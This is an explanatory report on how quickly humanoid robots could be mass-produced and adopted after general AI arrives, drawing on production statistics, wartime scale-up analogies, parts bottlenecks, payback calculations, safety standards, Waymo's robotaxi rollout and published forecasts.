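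If Binder is right, artificial muscles can take ten years to develop without delaying most factory automation. But engineers would still have to test new controllers on real robots and build prototypes of new combinations of familiar parts, such as a digger with arms. If each round of building and testing took four weeks, a team could complete 13 rounds in a year, compared with five at the human pace of ten weeks. That may be plenty for an arm on a wheeled base, but a large construction machine would take longer than three weeks to build.

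New hardware matters more where people can't rearrange the work to suit robots, such as when fixing the plumbing in an existing house. Robots might not be able to do that job until they have a better sense of touch.

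## How fast could capable robots be built?

Suppose engineers have solved those problems and a robot that can do most manual jobs goes on sale. Its maker could copy the controller to a million machines overnight, but would first have to build them. In April 2026, Denain and Rivière published the most detailed study of how long that would take. They assume that demand is nearly unlimited, that money is not a constraint, and that ordinary managers, engineers and factory workers build the robots.

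### Production in 2025 and 2026

Factories already make tens of millions of robots a year, but most of those are drones and vacuum cleaners.

| Type of robot | Built in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

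If the trend in humanoid production continued, factories would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière consider that very speculative. Doubling is easy from a base of a few hundred machines, and most buyers want today's humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots can't yet do much useful work. The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable, since customers use them for inspection and security. Growth can also stall, as it did for robotic arms, whose output leveled off for years before China's manufacturing expansion revived it in the 2010s.

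So far, humanoid production has stayed close to its trend. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 robots shipped in the first half of the year. The firm's latest figures, reported in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) and Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), add over 16,000 in the third quarter, for a total of over 38,000. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, 2026 will end at about 54,000, which is 3.4 times the 2025 total and equivalent to doubling every 6.8 months.

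Nobody has an exact count of how many humanoid robots are shipped. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that one tracker counted 19,100 worldwide in the first half of 2026, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed that Chinese companies alone had shipped over 30,000. The higher figure is less than twice the lower one, so the difference changes the timing of any forecast by only a few months.

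How the robots are used matters more. Counterpoint finds that over 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%. Both could be right, because renting out a robot to dance is both entertainment and a commercial use. In *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, Counterpoint expected logistics, manufacturing and the car industry to account for 72% of installations in 2027. That would be an abrupt change, especially as most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026 came from parks, shops and other public places.

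Shipments are a better guide than company targets to how fast robots can be built. Agility Robotics set a target of 10,000 humanoids a year for its factory, RoboFab, but Denain and Rivière put its output at 150 to 500. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that Tesla was building several hundred Optimus robots a week by September 2026, though the hands were breaking and suppliers couldn't keep up.

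In October Tesla announced that it had started producing its Optimus robot on a converted car line in Fremont, California, designed to make 1 million robots a year. Elon Musk, the chief executive, then told investors that making 20,000 a week, roughly the line's full capacity, was at least another year away (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). He also moved the first deliveries to other companies to late 2027. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) attributes the delay to the hands, durability and AI. Some companies are doing better than planned. UBTECH, a Chinese maker, for example, raised its 2026 target for one series from between 2,000 and 3,000 robots to 5,000.

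### When demand jumps

A robot that could replace a worker would sell far faster than a robot that dances. To estimate how production might respond, Denain and Rivière looked at products for which a war had suddenly raised demand. The table shows the factor by which output grew each year, before and after demand rose.

| Product | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
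| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They treat an acceleration of 1.4 to 2.2 as typical of the most comparable cases and apply it to a shock at the end of 2027. They expect factories to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year by then, with output doubling every nine months. The 2026 figures fit this well. In the third quarter, factories were making humanoids at a rate of 64,000 a year, and doubling every nine months would bring that to roughly 230,000 by the end of 2027.

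Output that doubles every nine months grows 2.5-fold a year. With the acceleration, it grows 3.5-fold to 5.5-fold a year and is 44 to 170 times higher after three years. That gives 9 to 34 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030, which Denain and Rivière round to between 10 and 30 million.

Robot production might grow faster than wartime production did, because replacing much of the world's manual labor would be worth more than any product in the table. It might also grow more slowly, because a wartime government can order a carmaker to build tanks. The wartime comparison doesn't show whether manufacturers could get the parts, so Denain and Rivière also estimated what factories and suppliers could deliver.

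### Factories and gears

Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. With unlimited money, a robot factory in China would probably take six to nine months to build, while a new one in most Western countries would take two years or more. Converting an existing car plant in the US takes six to ten months. Musk announced the conversion for Tesla's robot line early in 2026 and production began by October, which fits that estimate.

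Denain and Rivière estimate how much factory space robots need by assuming that RoboFab will reach 60% of its target. That would be 6,000 robots a year from 70,000 square feet, or 0.09 robots per square foot, close to the 0.1 cars per square foot that car factories produce. At that density, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000.

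These numbers are modest for a world industry, but they depend on robot makers becoming about as efficient as carmakers. At RoboFab's present output of at most 500 robots a year, the same production would need at least 1.4 billion square feet, or more than 250 of those factories.

Most parts are plentiful. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest parts are reducers, the precision gearboxes that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. The table shows how many humanoids could be built from the world's entire current output of each part.

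| Part | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers (thighs and other load-bearing joints) | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers (elbows) | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers (wrists and fingers) | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

Suppliers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year and a humanoid needs six, which limits production to 500,000 humanoids a year. The real limit is lower because other buyers, such as makers of industrial arms, also need reducers. The estimate also assumes a fairly simple robot. Tesla's Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies chose hands that complex, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers. Finger reducers are also much smaller, so suppliers might not be able to make them on their existing production lines.

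Reducers are still much easier to make than computer chips, because they require accuracy in micrometers, not nanometers, and no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 even without a shock, and think a shock could multiply it by 10 to 30, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Other suppliers would also have to expand. Ten million humanoids would need eight times the current output of torque sensors, although makers publish little about these parts, so the true supply may be larger than estimated.

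Considering the limits on both factories and parts, Denain and Rivière conclude that making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030. They call 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer production expands aggressively and several waves of factories open on time. More than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably simple hands. Building factories would take much of 2028, leaving only about two years of production at full speed. Their central estimate for four-legged robots, which are simpler, is 8 to 15 million a year.

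Even the lowest of these rates is well above forecasts that assume no sudden leap in ability. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030. The research firm Omdia, quoted in Fortune (2026), says annual shipments could pass 1 million by the early 2030s.

Denain and Rivière leave out the effect of robots helping to build robots, which they expect to shorten the timeline after the first few waves of production. They also leave out AI management, which matters more for the lag between general AI and robots because general AI would be available from the first day. It could design the production lines and look for substitutes when a part runs short. Musk says Optimus has about 10,000 parts and that the slowest supplier will set the pace of production, so faster problem-solving could help a great deal. But new machine tools would still take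 time to make and install.

### How much work would they do?

The number of robots says little until we know how fast they work and for how long. The worker-equivalent combines the two. If a robot runs *h* hours a day at a fraction *s* of human speed, the number of eight-hour workers it replaces is

*W* = *h* × *s* / 8.

This gives the same 0.83 of a worker as before for a robot that runs 20 hours a day at a third of human speed. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, cites an estimate that humanoids in Chinese factories are half as efficient as people, which would raise the figure to 1.25. Robots can also work at weekends, so over a seven-day week the slower robot replaces 1.2 people who work five days.

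The next table shows a rough calculation based on Epoch's scenario. It assumes output grows at a steady rate from 200,000 humanoids a year at the time of the shock to either 3 million or 10 million a year three years later. It counts only robots built after the shock, ignores breakdowns, and uses 0.83 workers per robot.

| Time after the shock | Robots built (3 million a year by year 3) | Worker-equivalents | Robots built (10 million a year by year 3) | Worker-equivalents |
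|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.3 million | 0.3 million | 0.4 million | 0.3 million |
| 2 years | 1.1 million | 0.9 million | 1.9 million | 1.6 million |
| 3 years | 3.1 million | 2.6 million | 7.5 million | 6.3 million |

The early figures are probably too high, because most of the new factories would still be under construction. Even if they were right, two years after the shock the world would have at most about half of the nearly 4 million robots needed to earn a trillion dollars a year at the full human wage.

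If 2 billion people do physical work, which is a low estimate, 6.3 million worker-equivalents would cover 0.3% of it. Even if each robot worked at full human speed around the clock, replacing three eight-hour workers, the robots would cover only about 1%. Other machines would add to this. If output of robotic arms grew as fast after the shock as Denain and Rivière expect for mature products, doubling every 10 to 16 months, it would reach roughly 3 to 8 million a year by the end of 2030. However, the arms would compete with humanoids for reducers.

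Doing half the work of 2 billion people would take 1.2 billion of the slower robots. If humanoid output kept doubling every year after the end of 2030, the fleet would reach that size 9 to 11 years after the shock, again ignoring breakdowns. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Lee allowed 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots, so this estimate is close to the short end of that range. On these assumptions, mass production could come within about three years, but it would take about a decade before robots were doing most physical work.

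### Converting the car industry

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd gets much larger numbers by assuming that carmakers switch to robots, as they switched to planes and tanks in the Second World War. The world makes about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kilograms each, they weigh 135 billion kilograms. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms, so the same weight would make 1.7 billion robots. Todd assumes that half of the capacity would be lost in the conversion and arrives at roughly a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years.

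Todd expects such demand because robots would be cheap. Suppose a humanoid costs $100,000 when makers produce 10,000 a year, and each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, as happened with solar power. A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings, which would cut the cost to about 11% of its starting level, or roughly $10,000. Spread over three years of continuous work, that is about 40 cents an hour before repairs and electricity.

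The weight calculation is the weakest step. Much of a car's weight is in its body and frame, while a robot consists largely of motors, gears and batteries. By Epoch's figures, a billion humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers a year, 2,000 times the present supply. A reader who knows manufacturing made a similar objection to Todd's estimate, arguing that the assembly plant is rarely the bottleneck because a large car factory depends on layers of suppliers spread across a region. Robots also need finer tolerances than cars, and every joint needs calibration. The reader thought the change would take 20 years.

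Production would also have to grow at an unprecedented rate. Going from about 54,000 humanoids in 2026 to a billion a year in five years would require output to grow sevenfold every year, whereas the fastest growth in Epoch's table, for synthetic rubber, was less than fivefold. Todd acknowledges that the change could take much longer. Without car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled every year.

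Todd's main reason to expect something faster is advanced AI. He guesses that a superintelligence could make the process 2 to 10 times faster than has been possible in the past, which would cut 17 years to between 1.7 and 8.5. An AI that had studied the production records of every large carmaker might plan a factory conversion in days and avoid many of the mistakes that slow down a new line. But the quickest conversions take at least six months even when the suppliers already exist. The suppliers for robot parts would not exist yet, so somebody would first have to build the machines that cut the gears.

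### An economy that builds its own workers

Binder accounts for that problem by asking how fast the whole supply chain could reproduce itself, including the mines, the power plants and the machines that make machines.

A simple case shows how the method works. Imagine an economy that makes only machines and needs only machines to make them. Each year, $100 of machines produces $70 of new ones, after paying for materials, and $10 of the old ones wear out. The stock therefore grows at a rate of 0.6 a year. If every new machine immediately starts making others, it doubles in

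ln 2 / 0.6 = 1.16 years.

Nobody would invest like this today, because there would be no workers to run the extra machines. If the extra machines can include robots that do this work, this limit disappears.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* does the same calculation for 398 US industries. It uses the input-output tables behind Binder's breakdown of tasks, along with data on how much equipment each industry has and how fast that equipment wears out. With robots at $30,000 each and computing in place of workers, Binder looks for the mix of industries that can grow fastest when, for every product,

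output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out equipment + *g* × equipment in use.

The growth rate is the largest possible *g*. If factories keep their present working hours, it is 0.56 a year and the economy doubles in 15 months. At emergency hours, it is 0.79 a year and the economy doubles in under 11 months.

Today's economy makes many consumer goods and services but not enough metal or machinery. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models how this mix could change, using a simpler set of 71 industries. In the model, a planner decides what to build next, limited by the equipment each industry already has and a rule that people's consumption may not fall. Machinery output doubles within months. Energy output takes longest to double, and Binder uses it as a measure of the whole economy because everything requires energy. Once he allows for construction delays and realistic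 saving, energy output takes four to five years to double, then a little over two years to double again.

In Binder's transition, the number of robots passes 20 million around year four and reaches hundreds of millions by year eight if equipment runs around the clock. This roughly matches the faster case based on Epoch's scenario, which would have about 22 million robots after four years if output kept doubling yearly. But Epoch's scenario starts with a surge in demand, while Binder's transition starts when robots and AI can already replace every worker.

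Several of Binder's assumptions matter little. He assumes that robots work at human speed for all 8,760 hours in a year. If they worked at a third of that speed for 20 hours a day, the economy would need 3.6 times as many, which is equivalent to each robot costing $108,000. Binder tested a harder case, in which robots and computing were both ten times as expensive, and the economy still doubled in just over two years at present working hours. That is a noticeable delay, though he writes elsewhere that a tenfold increase in cost would make no significant difference. Poorer metal ores have only a small effect. Oil would run short once the economy had grown about fourfold, and switching to solar, batteries and nuclear power would make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

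Investors wouldn't have to commit much at first. In a simplified model of the transition, investing 13% of GDP in the automated sector doubles total output in about five years, while investing 0.1% doubles it in about twelve. Starting with so much less delays the doubling by only about seven years because the automated sector itself doubles roughly every year.

Construction delays matter more. With round-the-clock operation and no delay, energy output doubles in 2.4 years. An average delay of four to six months raises that to about four years. Binder's delays are this short partly because he assumes that robots build day and night, but the first factories would need human builders. He accepts that early delays could be longer and that investors might hesitate to redirect their money. The model assumes no such hesitation and no investment in the wrong factories, so it shows the fastest growth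 that the equipment allows.

Industry-wide averages can also hide a shortage. When a reader suggested that advanced chips would hold everything back, Binder replied that chips were too small a part of the economy's equipment to do so, but conceded that a larger sector could hide a bottleneck. The model could hide a shortage of reducers in the same way, since it treats all machinery as one product during the transition.

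Binder thinks the maximum growth rate is higher than he first estimated. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* assumes producers can change their methods, for example by using more robot labor and cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and finds doubling times of four to eight months. Such fast doubling would matter much more in the second half of a decade than in the first two years, when the economy is still making the equipment it needs to begin.

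The rates apply only if machines can do essentially every job in the supply chain, and Binder estimates that today's hardware couldn't do a few percent of tasks, which would leave some work for people. Growth also requires demand for the output. One reader asked who would buy a car every other day, and another answered that countries in an arms race would never run out of uses for factories. Most of the robots in Binder's model would be building power plants and machinery, so hundreds of millions of them could exist while people still did much of the cleaning, cooking and house repairs.

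## What would slow adoption once capable robots are on sale?

A cheap robot could pay for itself very quickly, which is the main reason to expect fast adoption. In Binder's calculation, a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks if it works around the clock. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates about five months for a $100,000 robot, compared with a worker who earns $40,000 a year, assuming the robot works three times as many hours as a person and at twice the average worker's pace.

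Binder's figure requires a robot as fast as a person, a buyer with work for it at three in the morning, and no other costs. More generally, the payback time in weeks is

*C* / (*H* × (*sw* − *m*)),

where *C* is the cost of the robot and its installation, *H* is the number of hours it works each week, *s* is its speed as a fraction of a person's, *w* is the hourly wage it replaces, and *m* is the hourly cost of running it. The table starts with Binder's robot and makes the assumptions less favorable one at a time.

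| Assumption | Cost up front | Saving per hour | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's robot | $30,000 | $30 | 6 weeks |
| A third of human speed, 20 hours a day | $30,000 | $10 | 21 weeks |
| Installation costs three times as much as the robot | $120,000 | $10 | 86 weeks |
| One supervisor on $30 an hour for every ten robots | $120,000 | $7 | 122 weeks |
| One supervisor for every five robots instead | $120,000 | $4 | 214 weeks |

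With one supervisor for every three of these robots, the robots would never pay for themselves because the supervisor's wage would cancel the savings. Payback also depends on working hours. A workshop open 40 hours a week, with one supervisor for every ten robots, would need about eight years to recover its money. A general AI could improve most of these numbers because it could do much of the engineering and supervision.

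### Installation

The high installation cost in the table comes from the consultancy BCG, which estimates that setting up and re-engineering a traditional robot system makes up roughly 75% of its lifetime cost. The table treats the other 25% as the price of the robot. BCG thinks better software could cut this work by up to half, and halving it would shorten the payback in the third row from 86 weeks to 54. A general AI might save more, because much of the work is configuring software and adapting it to new products. But someone would still have to rearrange the machines, and the production line might have to stop in the meantime.

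Expensive installations are also risky if demand falls short. The Irish Times' *Don’t hold your breath for robots’ ChatGPT moment* reports that the US supermarket chain Kroger decided in November 2025 to close three of its eight robotic warehouses. At the same time, Kroger expanded its work with delivery companies whose self-employed shoppers pick the groceries by hand. Robotic warehouses need a minimum number of orders to make money, and a warehouse expert told the newspaper that projects can take three years to plan, so a wrong forecast is costly. Humanoids could reduce this risk, because a company could buy a few at a time and put them in a building designed for people.

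A robot that can do most of a job may still leave the employer with two systems to run. According to BCG, Amazon's Vulcan can reliably handle about 75% of the more than 1 million different items in the company's warehouses. The warehouses still need people to handle the other items, and a way to get those items to them.

### Rare failures and worn parts

Even a reliable robot can lose money if its failures are expensive. Suppose a robot does one-minute jobs, succeeds 99.9% of the time, and causes $500 of damage whenever it fails. The damage averages 50 cents per job, which is what a person on $30 an hour earns in a minute, so the robot saves nothing. Most failures cost far less than $500, and some, like dropping a towel, cost nothing, but a badly fitted pipe can flood a kitchen.

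Robots may also still need people's help in unusual situations. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has remote staff who help its cars when they get stuck. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 such stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles. If a car averages 15 miles an hour and each stop takes five minutes of someone's time, one person could in principle look after about 160 cars, compared with the ten robots per supervisor in the table. But Waymo's cars do only one kind of job, and the company has worked on it for many years.

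Wear adds to the running cost. If a $30,000 robot lasted only as long as NEO's rated life, about nine months at 20 hours a day, wear would cost $5.40 an hour. That is small compared with what Binder's robot saves, but more than half of the $10 an hour that the slow robot saves. Replaceable joints would lower the cost. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) lists durability, heat and component life as problems in continuous factory work, along with dust and reflections that disrupt a robot's vision.

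### Certifying a robot that can fall over

A safety system can stop a robot arm bolted to the floor by cutting its power when someone gets too close, but cutting the power to a walking robot may make it fall on the person. IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional association, points out that most existing safety standards don't cover this problem because they were written for robots that are fixed in place or stand stably without power. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

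To fill the gap, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is developing *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. In 2026, the standard was still a committee draft, with further rounds of comments and voting ahead. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a company that is helping to write the standard. That points to publication in mid-2028. The standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover homes, shops or hospitals. A separate second part will deal with how companies integrate the robots into their operations.

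European law is on a similar schedule. The EU's Machinery Regulation will apply from January 20, 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a July 2026 amendment moved the technical rules for high-risk AI in machines into this regulation, so that manufacturers should not need two assessments. The European Commission has until August 2, 2028, to add those rules.

None of this bans walking robots in the meantime. If a manufacturer follows an officially recognized standard, its machine is presumed to meet the law. Without one, the manufacturer has to show that the machine complies. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and to take account of the state of science and technology, to avoid liability. The lack of a standard mostly adds cost and legal risk. It would delay robots more if general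 AI arrived in 2027 than in 2030, when the rules for industrial sites should be ready. Companies can also avoid the problem by fencing robots off or using robots with wheels instead of legs.

Evidence of safety takes longer to produce than a standard, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a hospital wants to be 95% confident that a robot seriously injures someone less than once in 10 million hours. It would need a record of about 30 million hours without a serious injury, which 10,000 robots running 3,000 hours each could produce in a year. A general AI could test many dangerous situations in simulation, but a cautious buyer or insurer would probably still want evidence from actual use. Robots in fenced areas would supply only part of that evidence, since they rarely meet people.

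### Liability and resistance from workers

When a humanoid injures someone, the company that built the robot, the developer of its controller, the firm that installed it or the employer that used it could be at fault. Too few cases exist to show how courts would divide the blame. Waymo's position is simpler because it develops the driving software and runs the service. Robot makers could do the same by renting out robots and accepting responsibility for them, although each accident would then cost them more.

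Workers can also delay robots, especially where a strike is expensive. US dockworkers stopped work for three days in October 2024, partly over automation, and won a six-year contract that restricts it at East and Gulf Coast ports until 2030. That is much longer than a lag of one or two years. But few workers have as much bargaining power as dockworkers, and nobody can strike at a new factory that has no employees. Binder also thinks that more people might work in factories while the first robots and automated plants are being built. If so, resistance would be weakest in the industries that build robots and stronger in those that lose jobs early.

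### What robotaxis show

Robotaxis have already gone through many of these difficulties, so they provide a measured example of how long adoption takes.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2005 | A Stanford car wins a 132-mile driverless race across the desert |
| 2009 | Google starts the project that becomes Waymo |
| October 2015 | A passenger rides alone in a Google car on public roads |
| October 2020 | Waymo opens a driverless service to the public near Phoenix |
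| May 2024 | 50,000 paid rides a week |
| April 2025 | 250,000 paid rides a week |
| March 2026 | 500,000 paid rides a week |

A driverless service for the public came 15 years after the desert race. Six years later, Waymo had 4,000 cars, and it hopes to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Waymo's cars account for about 0.04% of the more than 300 billion miles Californians drive each year.

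Waymo's weekly rides grew fivefold in the 11 months after May 2024 and doubled in the next 11. The May 2024 figure comes from Oh's *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, and the later ones from InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. In early November 2026, the investment research firm Sacra still put the total at "more than 500,000". Waymo had aimed to reach a million by the end of the year, as the title of Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) indicates. One reason for the slowdown may be that Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. Hubbard found that Waymo's California rides fell by 3% in the third quarter, though September was a record month.

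Poor safety doesn't explain Waymo's small scale well. Waymo reports that across 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than human drivers would have had. The company measured this itself, but the sample is large. Expanding to new places still takes time. Waymo is preparing a service in Toronto and hopes to carry its first passengers there in 2028.

The 15 years before the public service are a poor guide to what would happen after general AI. Engineers spent most of them teaching cars to drive, largely without AI that could do research or write good software. Those years went toward the skilled-control milestone, which a general AI might reach almost at once. Even since 2020, engineers have done a lot of software work, such as teaching the cars to handle freeways and new cities.

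Waymo also had much less to gain than the buyer of Binder's robot. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). A robot that paid for itself in six weeks would attract money much faster. It could also start in a fenced factory, while a robotaxi has to deal with strangers on public roads from its first day.

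In other ways, robotaxis were easier to deploy than humanoids. Carmakers already knew how to build durable cars, roads follow common rules, and a passenger only needs an app, whereas a company that buys a humanoid has to fit it into its own work. Waymo's experience also suggests that a robot may not always be doing useful work while it runs. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of the miles Waymo's cars drove in California in the third quarter had no passenger. If a robot is useful only half the time it runs, it takes twice as long to pay for itself.

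### People with AI managers

General AI could raise physical output before there were many robots, by telling people what to do. In the Forethought paper, Davidson and Hadshar call this AI-directed human labor. A worker could wear a camera, microphone and headset so that the AI could watch the job and give instructions. An apprentice could repair a boiler with expert advice from the AI at every step. The AI could also plan the work of a whole factory and coordinate many people on a complicated project. This requires only cognitive ability from the AI, so it could begin as soon as general AI arrives, if people and regulators accept it.

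Davidson and Hadshar estimate the effect by multiplying three gains:

- Workers become about 2 times as productive. Within a company, the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one.
- Companies become about 3 times as productive through better planning, because the top companies already do about that much better than the average.
- The number of manual workers roughly doubles as people leave office jobs that AI has taken over.

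The product is 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which they round to about 10. They present it as a rough estimate, and it is probably too high. Multiplying the factors assumes they are independent, but a top company may owe part of its lead to better workers. It may also have better machines, which advice through a headset can't provide. If only half of each gain appeared, the product would be 1.5 × 2 × 1.5 = 4.5. Materials could also limit output, since a bricklayer who works twice as fast needs twice as many bricks.

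Even a smaller gain would change the market for robots. If millions of former office workers looked for manual jobs, wages could fall. If they halved to $15 an hour, Binder's robot would take 12 weeks to pay for itself instead of six, which would hardly matter. The slow robot with one supervisor for every ten machines would take 245 weeks instead of 122, even if the supervisor's wage also halved, so many companies would prefer to hire people.

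But the same workers could build robots. With AI directing them, they could put up factories and make gear-cutting machines faster. Robot makers would have good reason to hire them if demand for physical work kept growing. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to, because robots would get past the limit on how efficiently people can work. AI-directed labor would therefore probably make mass production of robots start sooner. It could also delay the point at which robots do most physical work, because cheap, productive people would remain a good alternative to robots in jobs such as cleaning and repairs.

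### Would competition force adoption?

Binder accepts that adoption takes time but argues that the delay would not stop automation. If one US state banned the robots, factories would move to another. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. An agreement between the two countries would also have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots. Binder concludes that at least one country would allow them, because doing so would make it vastly richer within a few years.

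China's policy supports the point about competing countries. Xinhua reports that in June 2026 the government began a program to put humanoids into regular use in selected settings by the end of the year and to create the capacity to deploy 10,000 of them. In August it proposed at least 100 standards for humanoids by 2028, so it was encouraging companies to use the robots before the standards were finished.

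Binder also expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled laborers than like cars or trains, and notes that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. That comparison fits software better than robots, which require planning, time and money, as The Irish Times points out.

Binder calls a few years of diffusion "a rounding error", because nobody knows whether general AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. This is reasonable if the question is whether an industrial explosion will ever happen, but a delay of a few years is longer than the one to two years within which robots are supposed to follow general AI.

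Competition would also push some industries to adopt robots faster than others. A furniture maker that refuses to use robots can lose its customers to an automated factory on another continent. Plumbing, cleaning, cooking, care and repairs have to happen where the customers are, so a city that bans robots from these jobs won't lose the work to another country. Local rules and habits could therefore hold back robots in these jobs for years after factories have adopted them.

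## What lag do forecasters expect, and why do they disagree?

Published forecasts range from no lag to several decades, but they rarely measure the same thing. Some count from when AI can do all cognitive work, while others give a calendar date without reference to general AI. The robotics milestone also ranges from a robot that attempts a spoken command to an economy that would keep running if every person died.

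### Forecasts that start from general AI

Eric Jang, who left Google to lead AI at 1X, argued in 2024 that AGI with a robot body and AGI without one should arrive at roughly the same time, because developers of robots and language models face the same engineering problems. A robot has to judge whether it can manage a task, much as a chatbot has to judge whether it can answer a question correctly. Once AI agents order taxis and deal with customers, their developers also have to handle the unpredictability that roboticists have always faced. Jang thought the hardware was ready too. Jang's employer sells robots, and the argument is about robots' skill, so it doesn't cover how long factories would need to build them.

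In a 2025 essay on what its author calls the Autofac Era, AI automates almost all mental labor within about three years and becomes able to automate almost all physical labor one or two years after that. The author attributes the delay to manufacturing and organized resistance by workers, but allows that there may be no delay, and describes the essay as an informal model without extensive research behind it. The scenario assumes that nobody has built AGI yet, because the author reserves that term for AI with motives of its own, but its AI would count as general AI if judged by ability alone.

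Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness, a series of essays from June 2024, treats robotics mainly as a machine-learning problem that automated researchers will probably solve. He expects factories to go from human management to AI directing human workers, and then "soon" to robots, but he doesn't put a number on "soon". AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has superintelligence arriving around the end of 2027 and companies converting car factories to make robots. In the scenario, production is on course to reach a million units a month by the middle of 2028, counting humanoids, self-driving vehicles and assembly machines together. Others have guessed that factories could make a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence.

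Sevilla and Edelman, researchers at Epoch AI, described a slower timeline in a 2025 podcast. They expected AI to do all cognitive tasks as cheaply as people by about 2034 or 2035, with a 90% range that starts in 2027 and ends between 2045 and 2050. In their timeline, companies then start building robots in earnest, and there are hundreds of millions or even billions of them by 2038.

Their arithmetic supports the lower end at best. At $100,000 per robot, $100 billion buys a million robots and $10 trillion buys 100 million. A billion would cost $100 trillion, close to the world's annual economic output. The price would fall as production grew, but Denain and Rivière think factories could plausibly build far fewer than hundreds of millions of robots within three years. Reaching that number would require AI to speed up manufacturing enormously.

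### Forecasts that start from today

People who build robots tend to give dates without mentioning general AI. Gao Yang, co-founder of the Chinese robot-software company Spirit AI, told Reuters in September 2026 that he expected a "GPT-3.0 milestone" by mid-2027. He meant that a robot given a spoken instruction would attempt the task with a reasonable series of movements. The comparison is modest, since GPT-3 came out in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT brought language models to a mass audience.

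In an interview published by AsiaOne, *Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026), Gao said he expects the first industrial uses within one to two years and simple commercial service jobs in about two. He thinks homes will be far harder. His robots succeed 90% of the time at simple tasks in orderly living rooms but still struggle with fine movements such as unscrewing a bottle cap.

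Elon Musk made a bolder forecast in May, predicting at least 100 million humanoids worldwide within five years, and perhaps a billion (EconoTimes, *Musk Sees 100 Million Humanoid Robots by 2031*, 2026). Even if output quadrupled every year from about 54,000 in 2026, factories would have built only about 74 million by the end of 2031. Few of the robots sold so far could replace a worker. Of the 36,000 that one research firm counted in the first half of 2026, only 6,000 were full-size humanoids with AI control. The others included small, wheeled and pre-programmed models.

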